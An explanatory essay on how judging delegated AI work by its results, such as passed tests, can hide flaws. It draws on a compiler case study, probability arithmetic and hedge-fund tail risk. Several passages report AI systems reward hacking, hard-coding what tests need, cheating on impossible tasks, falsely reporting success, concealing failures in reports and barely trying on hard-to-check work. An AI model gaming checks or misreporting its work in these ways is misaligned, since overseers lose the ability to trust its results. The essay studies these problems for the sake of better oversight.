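# How people lose the ability to judge AI work as more of it is delegated

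## What it means to judge work by its results

When people give a task to an AI system, they still have to decide whether to accept the work. They can check the system's steps and reasons, or they can look at how the work turned out. Longer and more technical tasks take more effort to check step by step, so people are more tempted to judge them by the outcome alone.

Suppose a manager at a software company asks an AI system to rewrite the part of a billing program that handles refunds. The system returns a change of 5,000 lines. It passes all of the company's automatic tests, and the manager accepts it although nobody has read it. The manager has relied on *outcome-based evaluation*, which means judging work by its observable results without following the steps that led to them. A colleague who read the 5,000 lines, worked out what each part does and asked why it was there would be using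 *process-based evaluation*, which means judging work by understanding and checking the steps and reasons behind it.

The manager has good reasons to rely on the tests. Passing them is evidence that the code works, a careful reading could take days, and human readers miss things too. Whether it was reasonable to accept the change depends on how reliably the tests indicate the quality of code that nobody has read.

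### When results are enough, and when they are not

The distinction between supervising process and supervising outcomes, as AI researchers now use it, owes a good deal to *The spectrum* (2022), part of an essay in which Ought, a machine-learning research organisation, explained its strategy. The essay, which also circulated as *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, places AI systems on a scale. At one end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. At the other, an algorithm tunes the whole system at once and people supervise only the final result.

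Some work can only be judged by its process. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its parts were well-understood modules. There were no earlier telescopes of the same design to judge it by. Archaeologists who date the oldest stone tools cannot check their answer against the event, so they reason from the magnetic minerals in the layer of sediment where the tools lay. Forecasts over decades and much of public policy must also be judged by process, because data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get.

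Judging work by its results is easy and fairly reliable when the results arrive soon, the task repeats many times, and failures are visible and do little harm. For example, a week of email can show which of two spam filters is better, without anyone needing a theory of why.

Process-based evaluation requires someone who understands the work, and it takes more hours as the work gets longer. It can also lead to a worse product. Ought concedes that tuning a whole system against a single measure will almost always improve that measure, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems with understandable parts performed much worse than those without. This concession is somewhat more credible because Ought was committed to building systems with understandable parts.

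An AI adviser on business decisions could learn from past decisions that made money, or from those that a well-equipped supervisor judged sound beforehand. In practice people mix the two methods. For example, the adviser could pick the option with the highest predicted profit from those the supervisor had already found sensible.

### Agents, scores and tests

The system in the refund example is an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Its core is a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Other software turns some of that output into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and feeds the results back into the model, which then produces the next step. Nobody writes out the sequence in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push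 Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes it impossible to list beforehand all the possible sequences of actions, or all the ways they might fail.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent that runs on the company's Claude models. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This is *delegated work*, in which an AI system chooses and carries out the steps, while people set the goal and accept the result.

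Training shapes which steps an agent tends to take. In the simplest version, the model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook chapter *Process Oversight* notes that machine learning has drifted towards scoring only whether the final output is correct, not how the model derived it. Two attempts that pass the same tests therefore earn the same score, even if one solves the problem and the other merely contains the answers needed to pass. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the way it is scored instead of doing the intended task.

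Developers measure progress in much the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes SWE-bench, a standard benchmark that gives a model a real project's code and a real bug report. The model succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

A software test is a small program that runs part of the software on an input somebody chose and compares the output with the answer they expected. For the refund code, one test might return a $40 jacket and check that the customer gets $40 back. If nobody thought to test a jacket bought with a half-price voucher, the code may refund $40 when the customer paid $20 and still pass every test. That is a *hidden defect*, a fault that the checks people ran do not reveal. Adding tests reduces the number of untested cases where such faults can occur, but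 it cannot cover every case, because even a function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion.

### One compiler, several verdicts

A real project shows how widely verdicts on the same piece of work can differ. Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines. He put most of his effort into the tests that steered the agents and did not supervise the code as they wrote it. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites and could build a working version of the Linux operating system, including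 its core.

A person who only watched Linux start would not have known that part of it was compiled with GCC, an established compiler written by people. On one common type of processor, the new compiler could not produce small enough code for an early phase of start-up, so GCC was used for that phase. Carlini disclosed this and warned that people who leave agents to work alone can easily see tests pass and assume the work is finished, when it seldom is.

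Other people then tested the compiler on programs that the agents had not been working towards. Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs to find cases where compilers produce wrong code. The new compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong, according to Regehr (2026), whose research group built both tools. Those rates are not directly comparable with the 99%, because a random program can be long and use many features at once, so a single fault anywhere makes its result wrong. But the faults were basic. In one, the compiler treated many numbers as if they could not exceed 2,147,483,647 and could then choose the wrong method of division for larger ones, a fault that a test dividing 10 by 3 would not reveal.

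Regehr asked another AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, to repair each fault as it turned up. After 11 repairs, overnight runs of about 200,000 random programs from each tool found no more faults. This counts in favour of judging work by its results, because much wider testing exposed what the original tests had missed, and the compiler needed only a few corrections. Regehr never studied the repairs, and said he did not know whether they were good in any sense beyond seeming to work.

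Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, read the source instead. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) reports that several design choices looked like optimisation towards passing tests. Most C programs use standard files called system headers, which are awkward to process. The compiler appeared not to process them at all, and Lattner found that it "hard codes in things it needs for its tests". Lattner concluded that it would not work well on programs outside its test suite. Regehr's overnight runs suggest that this was somewhat too pessimistic, at least for the part of C that the random programs cover. Still, reading the source allowed Lattner to identify a cause of failures and predict where to look for them, which a pass rate alone cannot show.

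Neither approach caught everything. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler fails to reject many faulty programs, such as those that declare the same name twice in one place. Random testing of Regehr's kind can't detect this failure because it compares what valid programs do when they run. Suitable tests were freely available, but nobody had added them to the suite. Stronger models have since followed Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the compiler, so the number of faults is a poor guide to what agents produce now. But the faults went unnoticed because the tests didn't cover them, and that could happen with a newer model too.

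### What is new about judging experts this way

People judged experts by results long before there were AI agents. Patients judge a surgeon by whether the knee bends, shareholders look at profits, and ministers act on forecasts from officials whose models they could not rebuild. During the 2010s, public reporting on American hospitals shifted from whether staff followed the recommended steps to how patients fared. *Decision making and accountability* observes that success can make people see brilliance where there was only luck, but laypeople often have no other way to judge an expert.

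But a layperson can usually rely on other experts to check the work. Another surgeon can read the notes, and an auditor can open the books. Even if the patient looks only at the knee, someone else in the profession understands the procedure. In the refund example, nobody does unless the company finds such a person. Agents are also produced differently from human experts. Roughly speaking, developers train an agent by making an enormous number of small adjustments to improve its score, and no surgeon is trained that way. Ought worries in particular that a measure that cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good becomes less trustworthy the harder a system optimises for it.

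Agents are easier to supervise than surgeons in one respect, because they can leave a complete record. Lattner could go through the compiler's entire history because Anthropic had published it. Asking the agent for an explanation is less helpful than it sounds. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A manager who accepts work because of a convincing explanation, without checking it, is still judging by results, because the explanation is itself an output.

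Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, identified this as a worry about AI in two essays. *What failure looks like* (2019) compares the early stages of the problem to the ordinary difficulty of supervising anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a future in which people end up judging a whole automated economy by its results.

### Three ways for evaluation to fall behind

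A company's records may show that nobody read a change, but they seldom show why. Sometimes people skip the reading for convenience. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and developers who do this may still be able to read the code. In other cases people cannot keep up, perhaps because there is too much work to examine, the work is too hard to understand, or they have lost the skill to evaluate it. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiring more reviewers helps if reviewers are short of time, but not if none of them can understand the code.

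*Too much work.* AI already produces a very large volume of code. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was adding to its codebase. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing a company filing, that Claude's share of contributions was above 90% in September and that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April, subject to engineers' approval.

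Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity and not value, but quantity determines how much a reviewer has to read. At a constant reading speed, one hour of daily review in 2024 would have become more than 45 hours a day. The relevant evidence is in working records of how much code arrives, how long it waits, and how much of it a person examines. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used such records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. These changes are a strain, but they also suggest that people in those firms were still reading the code. It would be more worrying if the review queue disappeared while the volume of code kept rising.

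Some work is *too hard to understand*, so extra time does not help people judge it, or does not help enough. To judge an agent's next action, a person has to keep track of its plan, its earlier actions and the current state of the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a simple question, such as why the agent chose one tool over another, can be unanswerable in practice. Records of everyday work are of little use for measuring this problem, because they contain only the faults that somebody eventually found. Measuring it requires an experiment in which the researchers know the faults beforehand, give capable judges plenty of time, and calculate the *false acceptance rate*, the share of flawed pieces of work that a check or a judge passes as good.

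*Lost skill.* In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues start from this idea in a position paper and add that newcomers may never acquire the skill. They draw on other people's studies to argue that the same is happening with agents, but much of that evidence comes from other kinds of automation. One employee quoted by Anthropic had gone about five months without writing any code, but that lack of practice doesn't show that the employee had lost the ability. To show a loss, researchers have to test people's unaided judgement before and after a long period of relying on AI, and compare them with similar people who went without it.

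## Why good results can stop showing good work

A passed test is evidence of good work only if bad work would probably have failed it. As tasks get more complicated, flawed work may start to pass nearly as often as sound work. The person who accepts the work then sees more passes than before but learns less from each one about whether the work is sound.

### A weaker check can produce a better record

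Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 jobs, and the agent does 800 of them soundly. Sound jobs pass the company's check 98% of the time, so 784 of them get through. Flawed jobs pass 10% of the time, which lets through 20 of the 200. The company accepts 804 jobs, and about 2.5% of those are flawed:

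(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.020 ÷ 0.804 ≈ 0.025

If the jobs become more complicated, so that the agent's mistakes are harder to spot but no more frequent, only the false acceptance rate changes.

| False acceptance rate | Jobs accepted out of 1,000 | Flawed jobs among them | Flawed share of accepted jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 804 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 60% | 904 | 120 | 13.3% |
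| 98% | 980 | 196 | 20% |

When the pass rate reaches 98%, the check is worthless, because a job that passes is as likely to be flawed as one that nobody checked. Yet the pass rate has risen from about 80% to the same level the company would see if the agent never made a mistake.

A pass rate of 90% is ambiguous too. The check may have weakened, as in the middle row, so that 13% of accepted jobs are flawed. Or the check may be as good as ever and the agent may now do 91% of its jobs soundly, in which case fewer than 1% of accepted jobs are flawed. The pass rate depends on both the quality of the check and the quality of the agent's work, so the company has to estimate one of them separately, for example by examining some accepted jobs much more closely than usual.

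A better agent can make up for a weaker check. If 95% of jobs are sound and 60% of the flawed ones pass, about 3% of accepted jobs are flawed, which is hardly more than in the top row. Accepted work therefore doesn't have to get worse as checks weaken, but if it did, the company's pass rate wouldn't show it.

### Which faults survive

These figures assume that the agent hands in each job once. In practice, an agent whose code fails a test usually repairs it and tries again, and this affects which faults are left. If a program contains 100 faults and the agent repairs the 90 that the tests can detect, the program is far better, but the ten remaining faults are all hidden defects that rerunning the same tests can't reveal.

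Starting afresh after each failure has a similar limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied models that keep producing new solutions until one passes. They took two collections of simple programming exercises and counted the solutions that passed basic tests but failed much more thorough ones. One such solution was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

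Weaker models produced such false passes more often. If only 80% of a model's passing solutions are correct, retrying cannot lift its accuracy above 80%. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will remain more accurate, no matter how much computing the weaker one uses.

Retrying can also make false passes more common because tasks differ in difficulty, even though each attempt is independent of the last. Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks, on which 90% of attempts are correct, and 50 hard ones, on which 2% are. Every correct attempt passes, and so do 10% of the wrong ones. After one attempt at each task, about 51 tasks have a passing solution, and about 5 of those solutions are wrong. If the agent retries until every task has a passing solution, about 42 of the 100 solutions are wrong. The extra attempts add about 12 correct solutions and 37 wrong ones, and nearly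 all of the wrong ones are on hard tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments. When they weighted the harm of a false pass at four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and false passes grew much more slowly for some than for others, so the figure of five is weak evidence about current agents. The ceiling on accuracy, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any model unless wrong work never passes, as when a proof-checking program verifies each logical step of a mathematical proof.

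### A best-of-many example

Some systems score several attempts and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and each correct attempt scores 80 out of 100. Wrong attempts usually score 60, but one in 20 of them has a feature that the scoring program badly overrates, and it scores 95. The winner among N attempts is correct if at least one attempt is correct and none is overrated. The probability of this is 0.975ᴺ − 0.475ᴺ.

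| Attempts | Chance that the winner is correct | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71 |
| 5 | 86% | 81 |
| 20 | 60% | 86 |
| 100 | 8% | 94 |

The first few extra attempts help because they make it likely that at least one is correct. Later attempts mainly add chances for an overrated one to get the highest score. Someone who watched only the highest score would see steady progress throughout.

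Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out the general case. With a large number of attempts, the average scores of correct and wrong answers hardly matter, because the contest is between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow bell curves, and wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy tends to rise at first and then fall towards zero. The turning point is at roughly

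N* ≈ exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² ÷ 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Suppose correct answers score 10 points more on average and have a standard deviation of 5. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 8, the turning point is at about 260 attempts. If theirs is 9, it drops to about 23. A modest change in how erratically the scorer treats wrong answers can therefore make a large difference to how hard anyone can safely select on the score.

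Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores behave this way. They took 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 answers, and scored the answers with six reward models (programs trained to rate answers). Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell, while in others it kept improving or levelled off. More selection is harmful only with certain scorers, but someone relying on the scores may not know whether theirs is one of them.

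Training applies the same kind of selection on a much larger scale. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this concentrates an agent's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They write about AI-run research into making AI safe, but the mechanism is general and does not require an agent that intends to deceive.

Impossible tasks show the effect most clearly because every pass on them must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Most real tasks are possible, but a manager who delegates a hard one often doesn't know beforehand whether anyone could do it as specified.

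### Failures that are rare or late

A long run of work without any visible failure is stronger evidence than a single passed test, but only a very long run can rule out a rare fault. If each job fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate consistent with the clean record at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

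After 300 refunds without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. It takes about 30,000 error-free trials to rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000.

A fault that rare still matters if it is expensive enough. Suppose each delegated job saves a company $100, but one in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $5 million. The expected loss is $500 a job, so the company loses $400 on average every time it delegates. But there is a 74% chance that nothing goes wrong in the first 3,000 jobs, in which case the accounts will show savings of $300,000. The risk of a rare but very large loss is called *tail risk*. An unskilled fund manager who takes this kind of risk can pass for a skilled one for years, because the returns don't reflect the risk until the loss happens.

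Automatic testing can supply failure-free trials with little effort. For example, the repaired C compiler had about 200,000 failure-free runs with each of Regehr's two program generators, so the 3/n rule puts its failure rate on such programs below about 1 in 65,000.

The rule also works only if failures show up promptly and future jobs resemble past ones. A fault that occurs only on 29 February won't show up in thirty thousand refunds processed in June, though someone who reads the code might find it in an afternoon. If a fault takes a year to cause visible damage, a three-month record will be clean however many jobs it contains. And if a company switches to a new model every few months, the old model's record applies only partly to the new one.

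### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after using them

Buyers cannot judge some features of a product even after they have used it. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these features "credence qualities", and economists now call products that have them *credence goods*. Repairs are the usual example. A driver pays a garage $900 and the car runs again, but the driver may never find out whether a $50 repair would have worked just as well.

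In a 2006 review, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer describe what can go wrong when the same expert diagnoses a problem and sells the remedy. The expert can do too little, do too much, or charge for work that nobody did. They also explain why such markets often work tolerably well. Competition can keep sellers honest if, for instance, customers can see which repair they received and sellers price repairs so that none is more profitable than another. Liability for failed repairs can also help.

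The refund program is only partly a credence good. The manager will soon learn whether customers get their refunds, but may never learn whether the code contains a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or whether a simpler design would have been cheaper to maintain.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides a limited amount of effort among several duties. If the employer rewards only the duties that are easy to measure, the worker shifts effort towards those and away from the rest. As a simplified example, suppose a programmer has ten hours to divide between passing tests, which is measured, and making the code easy to maintain, which isn't. The value of the result is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split is worth 25. Nine hours on tests and one on maintenance is worth 9, and ten hours on tests is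 worth nothing, although it is twice as much measured work as the even split.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only the part of a job that can be measured. AI developers have no close equivalent to a flat wage, because training by score changes a model only through the score. They can instead measure more of what matters, or judge some of the steps as well as the result.

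The comparison with a worker is limited because an AI agent does not get tired or prefer leisure, but there is some sign of a similar pattern. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI systems "seem to barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, mostly conceptual work and writing. This is a researcher's impression from using the systems, not a measurement, and limited ability could explain part of the apparent lack of effort.

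### The case that checking is easier than doing

The main objection to this argument is that checking work usually takes much less effort than doing it. If so, a company whose check has weakened can buy a better one and still save most of the cost of the job.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as the plainest example of a task that is easier to check than to do, since a puzzle may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and thorough tests make a programming exercise quick to mark. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, because developers can train AI on any task where they can score many attempts quickly, objectively and with little error.

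The requirement of little error is the hard one to meet. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, but a layperson who sees that photos load can't easily tell whether strangers can access private ones. A company that trained or selected agents based on the layperson's verdict would face the selection problem described above.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued most broadly in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that work is easier to check than to do. He starts with computer science, where most researchers believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Everyday life seems to offer many similar cases. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies assess employees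 in a small fraction of the time those employees spend working.

The example from computer science doesn't show that most work is quick to check, because that class contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Other work is easy to do but hard to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A buyer can reject any program that is not clear enough to judge, which works if such programs look unclear but fails if a program looks simple and has a subtle fault.

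Leike's best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there may take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, two committees would agree about 63% of the time even if they decided at random (0.25² + 0.75²). Two committees can also agree because both missed the same error.

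Leike acknowledges the exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements are a good example of a credence good, because buyers cannot tell what is in the pills without laboratory equipment and low-quality products often flood the market. Code from an untrusted system may also be too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, and rewriting it from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

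### The case against, and where each side is right

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks these exceptions are the usual case. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that most things in an ordinary house, such as the keyboard and the refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways the buyer never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that do not affect sales. Wentworth expects delegation to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people will accept work with flaws they did not know to look for.

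In one of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers build a product that works only if all of them do their part correctly. The product fails, and a worker wants to know whether their own part was to blame. If each worker gets their part right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. A failure raises the probability that any particular worker made a mistake from 1% to just 1.6%, so the result is nearly useless for judging one person's work.

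In another example, closer to the refund program, a contractor delivers a large piece of code, and the customer wants to know that it does what they need and has no security holes. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification, could in principle confirm this. But Wentworth says that writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code, and customers often do not know exactly what they want.

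Readers commented on the essay that a buyer doesn't need a perfect product. A keyboard with a few unnoticed faults is still far better than one the buyer could make, and the makers have usually solved problems the buyer never knew about. This shows that delegation can be worthwhile even when checking is poor, provided the hidden flaws are mild. The argument is much weaker when the flaws are serious, such as a security hole in a billing system.

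Leike mainly claims that checking work is easier than doing it, while Wentworth claims that checking is often not good enough. Both can be true of the same piece of work, and part of the disagreement comes from conflating them.

Leike and Wei are right about tasks where someone can define success in advance and easily test for all of it. These include puzzles, and computer-checked proofs if someone has checked that the formal statement matches what they meant. Many engineering problems with a measurable goal come close. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction within AI safety research in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), and is most hopeful about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods.

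Wentworth is right about work whose important qualities are hard to specify, must hold for every possible input, or become visible only much later. Security is the clearest case, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed. Large one-off projects, long-range advice and much research also belong here. Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into "crisp" ones, which have clear criteria for success, and "fuzzy" ones, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The problem is with fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because adding reviewers with the same bias will not correct the error.

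Leike's later view partly supports both sides. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic overall than before and reported good progress on problems where researchers could measure improvement. But Leike also said that a good part of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks had brought little progress, and that many current methods depend on people still being able to read and understand what the models produce.

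Even when work is much easier to check than to do, people may not be able to check enough of it. Suppose a job takes a skilled person 40 hours to do and 10 hours to check properly. One reviewer working a 40-hour week can check the work of four such people. If agents deliver 20 of these jobs a week, checking them properly takes 200 hours, so the company must hire four more reviewers, accept fewer jobs or check each one less thoroughly.

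## Finance: good records that hide the risk of rare losses

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, typically send their investors audited figures for gains and losses but do not have to disclose the trades behind them. Economists have worked out how a fund can report excellent results while running a serious risk of ruin. Official inquiries have documented what happened when investors and lenders relied on good records.

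### Selling insurance against a disaster

Suppose a company insures a client against a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening in any year and would cost $100 million. The expected cost is $5 million a year, but the company charges only $4 million. On average it loses $1 million a year, yet its accounts show a $4 million profit every year that the disaster doesn't happen. The chance of five years in a row without a disaster is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and the chance of ten is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

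After ten years, an investor will probably see $40 million of profit and no losing year. This record should reassure the investor only slightly. If the investor initially thought it equally likely that the company carried this 5% risk or no risk, ten years without a loss lower the probability of the hidden risk from 50% to 37% (0.60 ÷ 1.60).

Many financial contracts work like this insurance. A *put option* gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price. The owner of a share worth $100 might pay $1 for the right to sell it at $80 within three months. If the share stays above $80, the option's seller keeps the dollar. If it falls to $50, the seller must pay $80 for it and loses $30 on the purchase. A fund that sells thousands of these options earns a steady income in ordinary markets and takes a very large loss in a crash.

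Waiting for a longer record is rarely practical. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated that if a rare event has a 5% chance of happening each year, an investor would need 475 years of data to estimate that chance directly with a standard error of one percentage point.

### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

A skilled fund manager reliably earns more than the safe rate, which is roughly what government bonds pay. In *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill can produce the same record for years by making fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average.

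Suppose the skilled manager beats the safe rate by 4% every year. To match that, the imitator, who starts with $100 million in government bonds, needs to end the year with $104 million, leaving interest aside. The imitator sells options that pay out $104 million in total if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain day, and picks the level so that this has a 3.85% chance of happening. The fair price of those options is 3.85% of $104 million, or $4 million, so the fund now holds $104 million, enough to pay the buyers. If the market is above the level that day, the fund keeps all of it and has beaten the safe rate by 4%. If the market is below the level, the fund pays out everything and its investors get nothing.

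The chance of surviving one year is 1 ÷ 1.04, so the chance of surviving ten is 1.04⁻¹⁰, or about 68%. If the fund survives, the imitator's ten-year record is identical to the skilled manager's; otherwise, the fund is ruined. Higher returns are harder to fake. An imitator who aims to beat the safe rate by 10% a year has a 39% chance of lasting ten years. These probabilities are minimums, because buyers often pay a little more than the fair price for protection against a crash.

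The imitator can earn large fees without knowing how the skilled manager invests. Hedge funds have commonly charged "two and twenty", which means 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark. For a $100 million fund that beats a 5% safe rate by 10% a year for ten years, Foster and Young put the skilled manager's fees at over $80 million. The imitator, who adds no value, would earn over $40 million on average.

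If a manager's fee depends only on returns, investors cannot design it so that only a skilled manager would accept. An imitator collects the same fee as a skilled manager whenever the imitation succeeds, and faking the record costs almost nothing, so any fee that would attract the skilled manager also makes the imitator's attempt worthwhile.

Penalties don't solve this either. Suppose a manager must hand over a $1 million deposit, which investors keep if the fund collapses. An imitator who fakes the 4% record has a 32% chance of losing the deposit and a 68% chance of collecting the fee, so taking part is worthwhile only if the fee exceeds about $480,000. But a skilled manager could have invested the $1 million privately and made an extra 48%, or $480,000, over ten years. Both would therefore turn down fees below about $480,000, and a larger deposit would raise that threshold equally for both.

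This argument assumes that managers care only about their average earnings. A real manager might be too afraid of ruin to gamble, though Foster and Young reply that such a manager could spread the risk by setting up several funds with independent bets. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the published version of their work, concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two kinds of manager "solely on the basis of their returns histories". Most good records may still be genuine, but investors need other evidence to tell which ones are, such as knowledge of the manager's positions and strategy.

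### An excellent fund that required no skill

Lo illustrated the danger with an imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners. He applied a simple trading rule to real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 and compared the results with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
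| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The rule was to keep selling put options on the S&P 500 that would pay out if the index fell by more than about 7% within the next three months. It required no forecasting. The fund lost almost a third of its value in August and September 1998, but gained 27% in October and 23% in November and finished the year up 87%. An investor could easily have taken the recovery as further evidence of skill.

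The *Sharpe ratio* in the last row, a standard measure of performance, is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. It is supposed to be higher for managers who earn more without taking more risk. It works poorly for a fund that sells insurance, because returns hardly vary until the disaster happens.

The Sharpe ratio can even fall when investors do unusually well. Suppose a fund beats the safe rate by 4%, 6%, 4% and 6% over four years. The average is 5%, the standard deviation is 1%, and the ratio is 5. If the fund then beats the safe rate by 25% in the fifth year, its investors are much richer, but the ratio drops to about 1.1. A manager can therefore improve the ratio by selling the chance of exceptional gains, or by accepting a small chance of a huge loss in return for steadier income.

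William Goetzmann and three co-authors studied such tricks in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007) and showed that, under some conditions, there is a measure that managers cannot manipulate. It resembles the average satisfaction a cautious investor would get from each return, so a large loss counts for far more than a gain of the same size. An unskilled manager cannot raise this score on average by selling insurance, because the occasional disaster outweighs the good years. But the score is calculated from past returns, so the fund will still score well if the disaster has not happened yet.

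Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned in 2005 that this problem could endanger the whole financial system. At a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Rajan argued that pay tied to returns encouraged managers to take tail risks, and that comparison with rivals encouraged them to take the same ones. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise "largely misguided". *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* quotes a question Rajan asked in 2008, after the crisis had begun: "How can untalented investment managers justify their pay?" Rajan answered that they often did so by taking hidden tail risks.

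### Three failures

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. Investors earned about 43% after fees in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997. A committee of US financial regulators reported in 1999 that the fund had held more than $25 of assets for each dollar of its own capital. Banks that dealt with the fund could have insisted on seeing its total exposure, but they mostly knew only about their own dealings with it and trusted the partners' reputation. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, investors rushed to sell risky bonds everywhere, and the fund lost 44% in a month. In September, 14 financial firms put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse.

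Ordinary statistics would have been little help to those banks. In Lo's model, two funds have unrelated returns in normal times, but both are exposed to a shock that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any period. If the shock's variance is ten times that of each fund's ordinary returns, the correlation between the funds is about 1% over a long record but about 91% during the shock. An investor who held both funds to spread the risk would lose that protection during the shock, when it mattered.

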